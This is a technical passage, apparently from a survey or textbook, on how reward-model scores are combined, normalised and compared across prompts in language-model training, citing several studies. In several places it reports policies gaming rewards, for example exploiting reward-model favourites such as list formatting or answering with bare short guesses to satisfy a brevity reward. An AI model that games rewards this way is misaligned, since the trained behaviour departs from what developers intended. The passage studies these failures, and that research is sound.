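total = w · helpfulness + (1 − w) · harmlessness.

Setting w to 0.5 gives the objectives equal importance only if a one-point gap matters equally in both scores. Each score's unit depends on how consistently people labeled that objective. Suppose careful labelers judged helpfulness and hurried ones judged harmlessness, with the noise levels from the earlier example. Response A is one unit of utility better on helpfulness, and response B is one unit better on harmlessness. The fitted gaps are 3 and 1, so equal weights put A ahead by 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 point. The two improvements count equally only at w = 0.25.

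Even this calculation assumes that someone has decided how much helpfulness to give up for one unit of harmlessness. Neither set of labels contains that exchange rate, because the people who compared responses on one objective never had to weigh it against the other. Prompt offsets don't affect the comparison, because they still cancel between responses to the same prompt.

A weighted sum also trades objectives against each other at the same rate, however high or low their scores are. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) points out that several slightly good scores can offset one dangerously low score, and that the sum keeps rewarding gains on objectives that are already satisfactory.

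### The chance of beating a reference

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a different way of adding scores from a definition of what training should achieve. For a single objective, the argument has three steps:

1. Call a response good if a person would prefer it to a chosen reference response to the same prompt. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of this is p = sigmoid(r − r_ref), where r_ref is the reference's score.
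2. Aim for the policy that would result from sampling the starting model and keeping only good responses. By Bayes' rule, this policy multiplies each response's starting probability by p and rescales. Raising p to the power 1/β makes the push towards good responses stronger or weaker.
3. Training with a KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(reward / β). This equals p^(1/β) when the reward is the logarithm of p.

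The reward is therefore

u(x, y) = ln sigmoid(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)).

Wang and colleagues call this the log-sigmoid-centred transformation, where centring means subtracting the reference score. Fu and colleagues' PAR also centres the scores but uses p itself as the reward, which has both a floor and a ceiling. The logarithm of p has a ceiling of zero but no floor. Training with it mostly improves poor responses, because moving from four points below the reference to three below adds 0.97 to the reward, while moving from three above to four above adds only 0.03.

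The difference is large for high-scoring responses. If one response beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time, then with β = 1, training on raw scores multiplies the odds of the better response over the other by ten, while training on transformed scores multiplies them by 1.01. Wang and colleagues doubt that a learned reward model can reliably distinguish two such responses.

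### Addition as a logical AND

When there are several objectives, Wang and colleagues aim for responses that are good on all of them. If the judgments are independent, the probability that a response is good on every objective is the product of its probabilities of being good on each one. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so the transformed scores can be added.

Their example compares two responses on two objectives:

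| | Beats reference on A | Beats reference on B | Sum of raw gaps | Chance of beating both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced response | 90% | 90% | 4.39 | 0.81 |
| Lopsided response | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 0.45 |

The raw sums tie, so training on them leaves the odds between the two responses unchanged. With β = 1, training on the transformed sum multiplies the odds of the balanced response by 0.81 / 0.4455, or about 1.8. Giving objective A more weight in the raw sum would also favour the balanced response, but the same weights would favour a lopsided response that beat the reference 99% of the time on A and 45% on B. No fixed pair of weights gives the balanced response the higher raw sum in both cases.

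The independence assumption is about judgments of a single response, so it can hold even if more helpful responses tend to be less harmless. It fails if, for example, strict labelers reject a response on both objectives while lenient ones accept it on both. This hardly matters in the worked example, because the balanced response is good on both objectives between 80% and 90% of the time whatever the dependence, and the lopsided one between 44% and 45%.

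Assuming that the objectives are independent can matter when the chances are less extreme. For example, one response might have a 60% chance of being good on each of two objectives, and another might have chances of 40% and 95%. Multiplying gives 0.36 and 0.38, so the second response wins. But if the same people like the first response on both objectives, it is good on both 60% of the time. The second can be good on both at most 40% of the time, so the first wins. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate reward models can't be used to tell whether the same people like a response on both objectives. Checking this would take labelers who judge the same response on both.

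### How well the transformation works

Wang and colleagues tested the method on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. They used PPO to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2 model with a range of KL penalties, first on one objective at a time. The reference was a canned reply such as "I can't answer that" for harmlessness, and an estimate of the 85th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt for helpfulness.

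At every distance from the starting model, policies trained on transformed scores won more often than policies trained on raw scores, whether a larger reward model or a prompted PaLM 2 model judged the responses. Training on transformed scores also reduced the use of shortcuts that reward models score too highly, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

The team tested each part of the transformation alone on helpfulness. Centring changed nothing, as expected from the exponential formula. The log-sigmoid did worse than raw scores because, without a reference response, it bends every prompt's scores around zero, and the prompt offset makes that zero arbitrary.

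The researchers compared the transformed sum with the best of nine weighted sums, counting a response as a win if it scored above the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. The transformed sum did better in reinforcement learning and in best-of-n with up to 191 responses. The log-sigmoid preserves the order of each score within a prompt, so with only one objective it could not have changed which response best-of-n chose. The best-of-n gain must therefore come from how the two scores combine.

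However, the measure of success is itself a logical AND, which favours the method. A developer who would accept slightly less harmlessness for much more helpfulness might rank the policies differently. The larger reward model used to judge the responses learned from the same preference data as the reward models used in training, so it may share some of their errors.

### The reference sets the exchange rate

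The transformed sum still trades one objective against another, even though it has no explicit weights. A small gain in a raw score adds (1 − p) times that gain to the total, where p is the probability that the response beats the reference on that objective. If a response beats the helpfulness reference 90% of the time and the harmlessness reference 50% of the time, a small gain in harmlessness counts five times as much as an equal gain in helpfulness.

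Choosing different references can therefore reverse a decision. Suppose response X scores 2 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, and response Y scores 0 and 2. With both references at 0, the responses tie. Raising the helpfulness reference to 1 gives X a 37% chance of beating both references and Y a 24% chance.

In Wang and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, the best weighted sum gave helpfulness a weight of 0.6, so they raised the helpfulness reference from the median to the 75th percentile. They tuned the exchange rate between objectives based on results, as engineers do with ordinary weights.

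Label noise still affects the exchange rate after the transformation. For a response one unit of utility above the reference, the transformed gain over matching the reference is 0.64 with the careful judges and 0.38 with the hurried ones, which are closer together than the raw gaps of 3 and 1. But a response one unit below the reference loses 2.4 points with the careful judges and only 0.6 with the hurried ones.

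### Giving every reward the same spread

Many training runs now combine reward models with automatic checks. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rewards used to train Meituan's LongCat-Flash. Writing prompts have a length reward, a preference score rescaled to between 0 and 1, and a score for meeting written criteria. Mathematics prompts have rewards for correctness and length.

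The log-sigmoid is less useful when rewards can only be 0 or 1. It maps them to two other values, so if every objective has the same reference, the total is the ordinary sum, shifted and rescaled. Engineers more often adjust the spread of each reward. *MO-GRPO* (2025) reweights rewards by their variances so that they "contribute evenly", and *DARC* (2026) standardises the outputs of several reward models on each prompt because their scales and offsets can differ.

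*GDPO* introduces a widely compared method of this kind. For each prompt, it works as follows:

1. Sample a group of responses and score them on every objective.
2. Standardise each objective's scores separately within the group, as GRPO does with a single score.
3. Multiply the results by the chosen weights and add them.
4. Standardise these totals across the whole training batch, so that adding more objectives doesn't enlarge the updates.

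Ordinary GRPO adds the rewards before computing advantages. With two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, the better response gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether the better one scores higher on both rewards or scores higher on one and ties on the other. GDPO also gives +1 and −1 before the batch step when the better response scores higher on only one reward and ties on the other, but it gives +2 and −2 when that response scores higher on both, so it reinforces improvement on both objectives more strongly.

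Standardising preference scores can discard the most important information, which is the size of the differences between answers. Suppose one answer to a medical question is 0.1 points more helpful, and the other is 4.6 points more harmless because it avoids a dangerous dose. Under a plain sum, the safer answer scores 4.5 points higher. GDPO gives each answer +1 on one objective and −1 on the other, so they tie.

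Equal variance is therefore a convention, not evidence that the objectives matter equally. Bai and colleagues show that adding raw rewards amounts to weighting each standardised reward by its standard deviation. Conversely, *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) shows that GDPO weights each raw reward by w / σ, where w is the chosen weight and σ is the reward's spread among the responses to that prompt. This spread depends on which responses the policy produced, so if nearly all of them are harmless, small differences in harmlessness receive a large weight.

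### Does standardising help?

*GDPO* reports consistent gains over GRPO. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained to call software tools averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO, and it formatted 80.7% of its outputs correctly, compared with 76.3% with GRPO. In mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-7B was rewarded for correct answers and for staying under 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). It solved 53.1% of AIME problems with GDPO and 50.2% with GRPO, and it exceeded the length limit less often with GDPO.

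Normalising rewards separately also helped with continuous scores. In *BalCapRL*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write image captions using rewards for accuracy, coverage and language quality. The original model scored 70.0 on CaptionQA, which tests how useful captions are for answering questions. Adding the rewards before normalising lowered the score to 67.0, while normalising them separately raised it to 75.0.

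Other comparisons are less clear. Olaleye and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on another tool-calling task. With two rewards, accuracy on new prompts was 0.479 for GRPO and 0.474 for GDPO. With three, it was 0.397 for GRPO and 0.446 for GDPO, though GRPO's results varied widely between runs. With four, GRPO was level or slightly ahead. Bai and colleagues found that a small LongCat model scored higher on instruction following with GDPO than with GRPO (78.6% versus 76.5%), but lower on creative writing (24.0 versus 26.1).

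Normalising each reward separately therefore often helps when a large or variable reward would otherwise outweigh the others. None of these experiments measured whether the resulting trade-offs matched anyone's priorities.

### Correlated rewards

If two reward models measure nearly the same quality, adding their rewards counts that quality twice. When Olaleye and colleagues normalised each reward over the batch in their runs with three rewards, correlations between the rewards contributed about half the variance of the sum.

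Correlation between the rewards needs correcting if the weights are meant for the separate qualities behind the rewards, but not if they are meant for the raw rewards, as a company's stated exchange rate would be. To correct for it, Olaleye and colleagues tried whitening, which makes the rewards uncorrelated before they are added. With weights of 1 and 0.3, however, whitening turns the smaller weight negative whenever the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics run with one reward for correct answers and another for correct answers in the right format, training pushed the average format reward down from 0.67 to 0.13.

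Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, use correlation differently. GRPO divides the centred total by its standard deviation, which is

√(Σ σₗ · σₘ · ρₗₘ).

The sum runs over all pairs of rewards, including each reward with itself. σₗ and σₘ are the rewards' standard deviations, and ρₗₘ is their correlation. CorrGRPO divides the same centred total by √(Σ ρₗₘ) instead, so the rewards' scales no longer affect the divisor.

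In Hu and colleagues' example, each of four responses receives three rewards. Two of the rewards are almost perfectly correlated, and the third varies much more than either, accounting for 91% of the variance of the total reward. That variance is 15.55, so GRPO divides by its square root, 3.94. CorrGRPO divides by 2.32, the square root of the sum of the correlations (5.39), which makes all four advantages 1.7 times as large as under GRPO.

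Hu and colleagues prove that CorrGRPO leaves the trade-off within a prompt unchanged, because the factor is the same for every response. The third reward therefore still dominates the total, but CorrGRPO does change how strongly each prompt counts in the batch. With only one reward, the divisor is 1, so CorrGRPO only subtracts the mean. Some of its gains may therefore come from removing the division by the standard deviation.

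The gains were large in some tests. Hu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model with seven rewards for qualities such as valid syntax, passing tests and speed. It solved 24.1% of new LeetCode problems, compared with 15.8% when trained with GRPO and 16.2% with GDPO. They also trained agents to complete tasks while resisting malicious instructions hidden in the data they read. On AgentDojo, which tests this, a combined measure of usefulness and security rose from 60.1% to 89.6% for a 3-billion-parameter model but fell from 80.3% to 79.6% for an 8-billion-parameter one. These rewards came mostly from automatic checks, and the experiments don't show how the method handles scores learned from comparisons.

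### When the easier objective wins

Even a correct exchange rate between objectives may not control what the policy learns. In *GDPO*'s mathematics experiments, halving the weight on the length limit barely changed how often answers exceeded it. Only reducing the weight to 0.25 had a clear effect. The policy learned to stay within the limit first because that is easier than solving the problem.

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) reports more severe failures. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was rewarded for correct answers and for answers under 200 tokens. When trained on correctness alone, the model solved 63% of test problems within four attempts. Adding the two rewards lowered this to 22%, because the model learned to reply with a bare guess of about nine tokens. Standardising each reward separately also gave 22%, and weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity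 gave 21%.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which helps explain why the small weight failed. On a hard problem, every response in a group may be wrong and only some may be short. The long responses then get a reward of 0 and the short ones get 0.1. These rewards standardise to the same advantages as 0 and 1, so the weight has no effect on the prompts where correctness is hardest to learn.

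A literal AND, which rewarded only answers that were both correct and short, also ended at 22%. A correct long answer earned nothing, while a bare guess was sometimes right and earned the reward. This result doesn't refute Wang and colleagues' transformed sum of continuous scores, which gives credit for partial progress, but it shows that requiring every objective at once can still favour a shortcut.

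### Other ways to state the trade-off

A gate gives one objective priority by rewarding a second objective only when the first is met. Li and colleagues propose a gate that gives a wrong answer 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. A model trained with it solved 58% of the problems, with answers 44% shorter than those from correctness-only training. *GDPO* likewise gave the length reward only for correct answers, which raised DeepSeek-R1-7B's AIME score from 53.1% to 57.7% and the share of overlong answers from 0.2% to 12.3%.

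Someone still has to choose which objective comes first. Li and colleagues automate this choice by training briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that moves the policy least. In every test this was correctness, because the other rewards encouraged unusual shortcuts. But small movement indicates that a reward is hard to exploit, not that it is important. The method also assumes a single primary objective, and a developer may want neither helpfulness nor harmlessness to always come first.

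A network can instead learn weights that vary with the prompt. To learn the right trade-off, it needs people's overall judgments of pairs in which each response is better on a different objective. Pairs in which one response is better on both don't show how much of one objective people would give up for the other.

Engineers can instead use a constraint, maximising helpfulness while requiring average harmlessness to reach a chosen level. Hu and colleagues describe how Safe RLHF does this with a multiplier that changes during training, growing while harmlessness is too low. The multiplier acts as the exchange rate between the two scores, so engineers set that rate indirectly when they choose the required level. In Li and colleagues' brevity test, a constraint-based method solved only 22% of the problems.

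Engineers can also ask people directly for the exchange rate between objectives. If people are indifferent between a response that is three points more helpful and one that is one point more harmless, harmlessness should have three times the weight. This rate holds only for a particular pair of reward models. If training on more consistent labels tripled the gaps between harmlessness scores, the same preferences would require equal weights. The rate may also differ between a poem and a medical question, or between mild and serious harm, so people have to say which cases it applies to.

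Normalisation can change the trade-off set by the weights. Suppose the weights are 1 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and on some prompt the scores have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1. GDPO divides each score by its standard deviation, so the effective weights on the raw scores are 0.5 and 30. A point of harmlessness then counts 60 times as much as a point of helpfulness, instead of three times.

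## Can scores be compared across prompts?

Engineers also compare scores for answers to different prompts. Teams filter training data by scoring a large pool of responses and keeping the highest-scoring ones, whichever prompts they answer. Services route queries by predicting how well each of several language models would answer and weighing the improvement in quality against the cost. Evaluators rank language models by averaging a reward model's scores over many prompts.

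A prompt offset can easily distort filtering. Suppose a team takes the two medical answers and two poems from the earlier example and keeps the two highest-scoring of the four:

| Offset added to both poems | Medical answers | Poems | Answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 and 3.9 | −2.0 and −3.1 | Both medical answers |
| 6 | 5.0 and 3.9 | 4.0 and 2.9 | The better answer to each prompt |
| 9 | 5.0 and 3.9 | 7.0 and 5.9 | Both poems |

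The ranking within each prompt is the same in every row, and so is the fit to the labelers' comparisons.

An offset does no harm to a benchmark in which every language model answers the same prompts, because it shifts all the averages equally. It can matter when the models answer different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) gave each of five language models one of four sets of prompts at random, and repeated this 20 times. The ranking by average score differed from the ranking on the full set of prompts in 0 to 12 of the 20 trials, depending on the reward model. Some of these differences would occur even with perfect scores, since a language model that draws easy prompts gives better answers.

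### Selecting the best 30% of a pool

Poolwise is a protocol for testing how well a reward model filters a pool:

1. Collect responses to many prompts, with a quality label for each response from an outside source, such as a human rating.
2. Score every response and keep a fixed share of the pool, usually the top 30%.
3. Report the average label of the responses kept.
4. Report separately how often the reward model puts two responses to the same prompt in the right order.

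The main pool comes from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which one person rated each response's helpfulness from 0 to 4. The pool has 378 prompts with four responses each, so keeping 30% leaves 454 responses. A random selection has an average rating of 2.83, and selecting the highest-rated responses gives 3.73.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested six reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, first on their raw scores and then after centring. To centre a score, they subtracted the average score of twelve other responses to the same prompt, which two small language models had written. Centring removes the prompt offset and leaves every ranking within a prompt unchanged. It lowered the quality of the selection for all six models:

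| Reward model | Learned from | Average rating, raw scores | Average rating, centred scores | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 3.27 | 2.94 | −0.33 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 3.24 | 2.98 | −0.26 |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 3.20 | 3.06 | −0.15 |
| ArmoRM-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | 3.20 | −0.13 |
| URM-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | 3.13 | −0.15 |
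| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | 3.25 | −0.07 |

Centring changes the selection's average rating by the share of responses it replaces, multiplied by the difference in average rating between the new responses and the ones they displace. For the first model, centring replaced half the selection. The new responses averaged 2.65 and the displaced ones 3.31, so the selection's average fell by 0.5 × 0.66 = 0.33 points.

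Two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, gave similar results as judges. Each scored every response by rating it ten times and averaging the ratings. Centring lowered the helpfulness of the selected responses by 0.10 points with Sonnet and 0.22 with Haiku.

The result mostly held in two other pools. In a pool of responses to instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, the share of selected responses that complied fell by 6 to 11 percentage points for all six reward models. In a pool of news summaries, the selected summaries covered less of the key content for five of the six models, though one of those drops could be due to chance. ArmoRM's selection hardly changed.

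Centring should have improved the selections if the raw score levels were only noise, so the levels must contain useful information. This doesn't mean that the offsets are close to zero. Centring would probably reduce the quality of the selections even with a perfect scorer, because people answer some prompts better than others and the average score of the twelve reference responses partly reflects this. The size of the loss also depends on who writes the references. With six references from a third model, Phi-3.5-mini, the losses ranged from 0.02 to 0.26 points.

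The levels also vary more across prompts than the human ratings do. About 26% of the variance in HelpSteer's human ratings lies between prompts, compared with 45% to 65% for the scores of the 18 open models and judges tested. Random error in the ratings explains some of this difference, and correcting for it raises the human share to somewhere between 32% and 55%. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, almost none of the variance in the ratings lies between prompts, but 34% to 64% of the variance in the six reward models' scores does.

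Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also split each reward model's shortfall from the best possible selection into two parts. Taking too many responses from some prompts and too few from others accounted for 0.36 to 0.48 points, while misordering responses to the same prompt accounted for only 0.04 to 0.06. Some of this shortfall can't be recovered, because lucky errors in the ratings inflate the best possible result. Even so, better comparisons across prompts could improve these selections much more than better rankings within each prompt.

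### Training on the average rating

The researchers then trained their own reward models to see whether teaching a network the right levels improves its selections. For n responses to one prompt, let eⱼ be the score of response j minus its rating. The average squared error splits into two parts:

(1/n) Σ eⱼ² = (1/n) Σ (eⱼ − ē)² + (r̄ − h̄)².

Here ē is the average error, r̄ the average score and h̄ the average rating. The sum on the right depends only on the gaps between scores, while (r̄ − h̄)² depends on their level. Suppose two responses have ratings of 4 and 2 and scores of 3 and 2. The errors are −1 and 0, so the average squared error is 0.5. Half of it comes from the gap, which is 1 instead of 2, and half from the average score, which is 2.5 instead of 3.

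Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained Qwen3 networks with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 5,239 HelpSteer prompts. Some networks learned each prompt's correct average rating. Others learned the average rating of a different prompt, chosen at random, and the rest had no target for the average. Each version had five training runs, with the same starting weights and order of data across versions. On 1,123 new prompts, the results were:

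| Target for the average score | Correct order within prompts, 1.7B | Average rating of selection, 1.7B | Correct order within prompts, 0.6B | Average rating of selection, 0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct average | 75.3% | 3.35 | 73.4% | 3.30 |
| Another prompt's average | 74.7% | 3.23 | 73.7% | 3.18 |
| None | 76.1% | 3.23 | 74.2% | 3.20 |

At both sizes, the networks without a target for the average ranked responses to the same prompt best, but they selected worse responses from the pool than the networks trained on correct averages. Training on correct averages gave better selections than either alternative in every matched pair of runs. A random selection from this pool averages 2.85, and the best possible selection averages 3.81. The larger network achieved 52% of the possible improvement over random selection with correct averages and 39% without them.

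A second experiment added the Bradley-Terry loss to the comparison. The researchers trained networks on 6,667 pairs of responses from HelpSteer2 and tested them on the 378 HelpSteer prompts. The 1.7-billion-parameter network trained on correct averages selected responses with an average rating of 3.22, compared with 3.04 for the one trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The two ranked responses within a prompt about equally well, at 68.1% and 66.8%.

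Learning the levels explains only part of this difference. A network trained only on the rating gaps, with no target for the average, reached 3.16. It achieved about two thirds of the improvement over Bradley-Terry, perhaps because ratings also show how much better one response is than the other.

### Why free offsets can still be useful

The three reward models trained on comparisons lost at least as much from centring as nearly all of those trained on ratings, even though the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't constrain their levels. The most likely explanation is that a network scores every prompt with the same weights, so it can't set each prompt's offset separately.

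The last layer shows how this could work. It multiplies each feature of a prompt and response by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. A comparison changes a weight only if the two responses differ in that feature. Features of the prompt alone are the same for both responses, so comparisons don't change their weights in the last layer. But suppose the network learns from many comparisons to subtract three points for a factual error. The same weight applies to a prompt where all four responses contain an error, so all four score three points lower. The drop isn't needed to rank those four responses, but it is useful for filtering. Training also changes the network's earlier layers, so this is only a sketch of what happens in a full network.

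Two results from Poolwise fit this explanation. The larger network trained on HelpSteer2 pairs without a target for the average still lost 0.16 points from centring, so its levels contained useful information that nobody had trained it to provide. Poolwise also replaced every prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." The correlation between the reward models' average score for a prompt and its average human rating then fell from between 0.40 and 0.58 to between −0.03 and 0.15. So the useful information in the levels seems to depend on how well the responses fit their prompt, although such an unusual input may also have disrupted the scores in other ways.

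Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) offer two similar reasons as speculation in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*. Preference datasets usually have many prompts with only a few responses each, so using one scale for all prompts may help a network generalise. Some responses, such as refusals, may also get low scores whatever the prompt, which would give different prompts a shared low point.

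### Sending each query to the right model

Hasanaliyev and colleagues tested whether a prompt alone is enough to predict how well a language model will score on it. They had five language models answer 4,000 prompts 32 times each and averaged a reward model's scores. They fitted a linear formula that predicts this average from an embedding, a list of numbers summarising the prompt's meaning.

On new prompts, the formula explained 46% to 59% of the variance in average scores from one reward model, OpenAssistant-RM. It explained 29% to 45% for a second reward model and 22% to 44% for a third. It did worse within single categories such as mathematics, where it sometimes predicted no better than the category's average.

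The levels therefore follow a pattern across prompts, but that doesn't make them accurate. If a reward model added three points to every coding answer, the formula would learn to predict those points even though they wouldn't reflect quality.

Routing avoids this problem because it compares language models on the same prompt. The router sends prompt x to the model i with the highest value of

predicted score of model i on x − λ · cost of model i,

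where λ is the price of computation in reward points. An offset raises every model's predicted score equally, so it doesn't affect the choice. But the router does need a common unit. Suppose a larger model would improve the answer to a medical question by 1.5 points and a poem by 0.5, and its extra cost is equivalent to 1 point. The router uses the larger model only for the medical question. If hurried labelers judged the poems, the gaps between poems would be too small, and the router would spend too little on them.

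The router balanced score and cost better than sending every prompt to the same model. With two of the three reward models, it also did better than a rule that was given each prompt's category and used the best model for that category. The reward models used to train the router also scored its choices, so these tests couldn't show whether a point meant the same improvement on every prompt. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. On those questions, a point always means the same improvement if all correct answers are worth the same.

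### Moving a cutoff to new data

Keeping the top 30% of a pool requires only that scores within that pool be comparable. A fixed cutoff also requires a given score to mean the same thing on new data. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski chose cutoffs that kept 30% of the responses in one half of the HelpSteer pool. The same cutoffs kept 26% to 35% of the other half. On HelpSteer2, the cutoffs kept 46% to 60% of responses for five of the six reward models and about 32% for the sixth.

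A larger share of the responses kept from HelpSteer2 were poor, so better responses may not fully explain its higher acceptance rate. Responses rated below 2 made up 0.4% to 3.1% of those kept in the original half and 3.4% to 8.5% of those kept in HelpSteer2. Different people rated the two datasets under different instructions, so part of this increase may come from stricter ratings. A team that applies a cutoff to new data would need new ratings to find out how good the accepted responses are.

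### Does better filtering produce a better model?

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether the choice between raw and centred scores matters for the model trained on the selected data. They filtered a pool of training data with each kind of score, keeping 30% each time. The two selections shared a little under half their examples. They then used DPO to train copies of a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each selection. All the trained copies won 50% to 51% of comparisons with the original model, and neither of the two judges preferred the copies trained on one selection over those trained on the other.

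This test was too weak to show that the filtering makes no difference. Training had barely improved the model with either selection, so there was little room for a difference to appear. The judges were also unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, one judge chose the same answer both times on about a quarter of the prompts, and the other on about a tenth. Poolwise therefore shows that raw scores select responses with higher ratings, but not that training on those responses produces a better model.

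### Learning levels from users' reactions

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) are more critical of conventional reward models. They trained their own model, WildReward, on users' replies to chatbot answers in WildChat, a dataset of real conversations. Another language model sorted these replies by level of satisfaction, from explicit rejection to explicit approval. Removing neutral replies left 186,000 labeled answers. The researchers used ordinal regression, so WildReward predicts the level of satisfaction with a single answer without comparing it to another.

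WildReward tested scores across prompts on 948 responses from other WildChat conversations, each labeled by whether the user accepted or rejected it. The test measured how often a randomly chosen accepted response scored higher than a randomly chosen rejected one. The two responses nearly always answer different prompts, so the measure depends heavily on score levels. The WildReward model did much better on this measure than conventional reward models trained on comparisons.

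This is consistent with Poolwise because the two studies make different comparisons. Poolwise compares a reward model's raw scores with the same scores after centring, and finds that keeping the levels is better than removing them. Peng and colleagues compare conventional reward models with one trained on levels, and find that the conventional models' levels could be improved. Poolwise's training experiments support this finding, since correct average ratings improved the selections.

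WildReward also had an advantage because its training labels and the test labels came from the same source and nearly the same procedure. If users complain more often about some kinds of request than others, WildReward could have learned this, but the other reward models could not have. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested the 8-billion-parameter WildReward on HelpSteer, it selected responses with an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the six conventional models. Centring lowered this by 0.17 points, also within their range. WildReward's advantage in predicting users' reactions therefore did not carry over to selecting responses that HelpSteer's annotators rated as helpful.

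Users' reactions can also set scores at the wrong level. People often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a harmful request, and Peng and colleagues corrected 572 labels based on such complaints, fewer than one in 300 of all labels. Without the corrections, the 4-billion-parameter WildReward scored the refusal higher in only 28.5% of test pairs where refusing was right. With them, it did so in 90.4%, but its accuracy on harmless requests that should be answered fell from 97.0% to 72.0%.

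### When an offset affects the choice within a prompt

A true prompt offset cannot change which response to a prompt scores highest, but *Removing Prompt-template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar effect that can. Suppose every training response to a request for an academic paper is a paper, and every response to a request for a short brief is a brief. Papers are then never compared with briefs, so the comparisons don't determine which format should score higher. If papers happen to score higher, the network may give the extra points for the format of the response instead of for the prompt. During reinforcement learning, the policy may then answer a request for a brief with a paper, which may score higher than a good brief.

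In their example, a user asks for an advertising phrase about healthy eating. An ordinary reward model preferred a technical article (−3.01) to an advertisement (−3.15). A reward model trained with their correction preferred the advertisement (−4.19) to the article (−5.76).

The correction adds a second output to the reward model, which predicts a baseline C(x) from the prompt alone. The training loss then includes the penalty

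η · [(r(x, y_w) − C(x))² + (r(x, y_l) − C(x))²],

where y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one and η is a weight, set to 0.05 in the main experiments. The penalty trains C(x) to match the average score for the prompt. Before reinforcement learning, engineers subtract C(x) from the score.

The change in ranking must come from the penalty's effect on training, because subtracting C(x) shifts the scores of the article and the advertisement by the same amount. For a single pair, the penalty is smallest when C(x) is midway between the two scores, and it then equals η/2 times the squared gap. It therefore acts mainly as a penalty on large gaps. This may weaken the preference for a format, but it can also weaken preferences for quality.

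The correction had mixed results on Llama-2-7b, an older and fairly weak model. After reinforcement learning, the model's score on DROP, a reading test, rose from 29.5 to 31.6, but its score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 3.09 to 2.98 out of 10. The reward model's accuracy on chat comparisons fell from 89.7% to 74.0%. Also correcting for response length raised the MT-Bench score to 3.67. Wang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can make the reward model less accurate.

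### Good agreement overall, poor choices within a prompt

Scores can also have useful levels but be poor at choosing between responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this with 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 scored four responses to each prompt from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference scores, which stood in for true quality.

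Across all the responses, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores, a level many teams would accept. But choosing the response the judge scored highest for each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

To find out why, Landesberg split each score into its prompt's average and the response's difference from that average. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Within prompts, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was only 0.27. These figures imply that agreement about prompts contributed about 0.41 of the overall correlation of 0.47. Agreement about responses to the same prompt, which is the only kind that matters for best-of-n, contributed only about 0.06.

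Ties made the choices worse. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores, and two responses to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time. When Landesberg asked the judge to compare pairs of responses directly, ties became rare, and choosing between two responses achieved 61% of the possible improvement, up from 21%. But the gain was not reliable, because direct comparison did worse than separate scores in a stricter test with four responses per prompt and a full set of comparisons.

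Recalibrating the scores did not help either. Landesberg fitted increasing curves that brought five judges' scores closer to the reference scores. This raised their overall correlation by about 23% on average but left the judges' choices almost unchanged, because the curves preserve the order of the scores.

The choice of test responses can hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response for each prompt, the overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing among the original four responses.

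## Can a fixed score decide when to refuse?

Suppose a user asks how much of a drug is safe to take, and the policy drafts four answers that all recommend a dangerous dose. Best-of-n returns the least dangerous of the four. To reject them all, engineers need a cutoff on the score. Unlike a ranking, a cutoff needs a score with the same zero and unit on every prompt. To set the cutoff, someone also has to judge how bad a harmful answer is compared with a needless refusal.

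### Two costs and a cutoff

The calculation is simple when the score is a calibrated probability of harm, so that 20% of the responses scored 0.2 really are harmful. Let p be that probability, M the cost of releasing a harmful response and N the cost of withholding a harmless one. Releasing the response costs p · M on average, and refusing costs (1 − p) · N. Refusing is cheaper when

p · M > (1 − p) · N, or equivalently p > N / (M + N).

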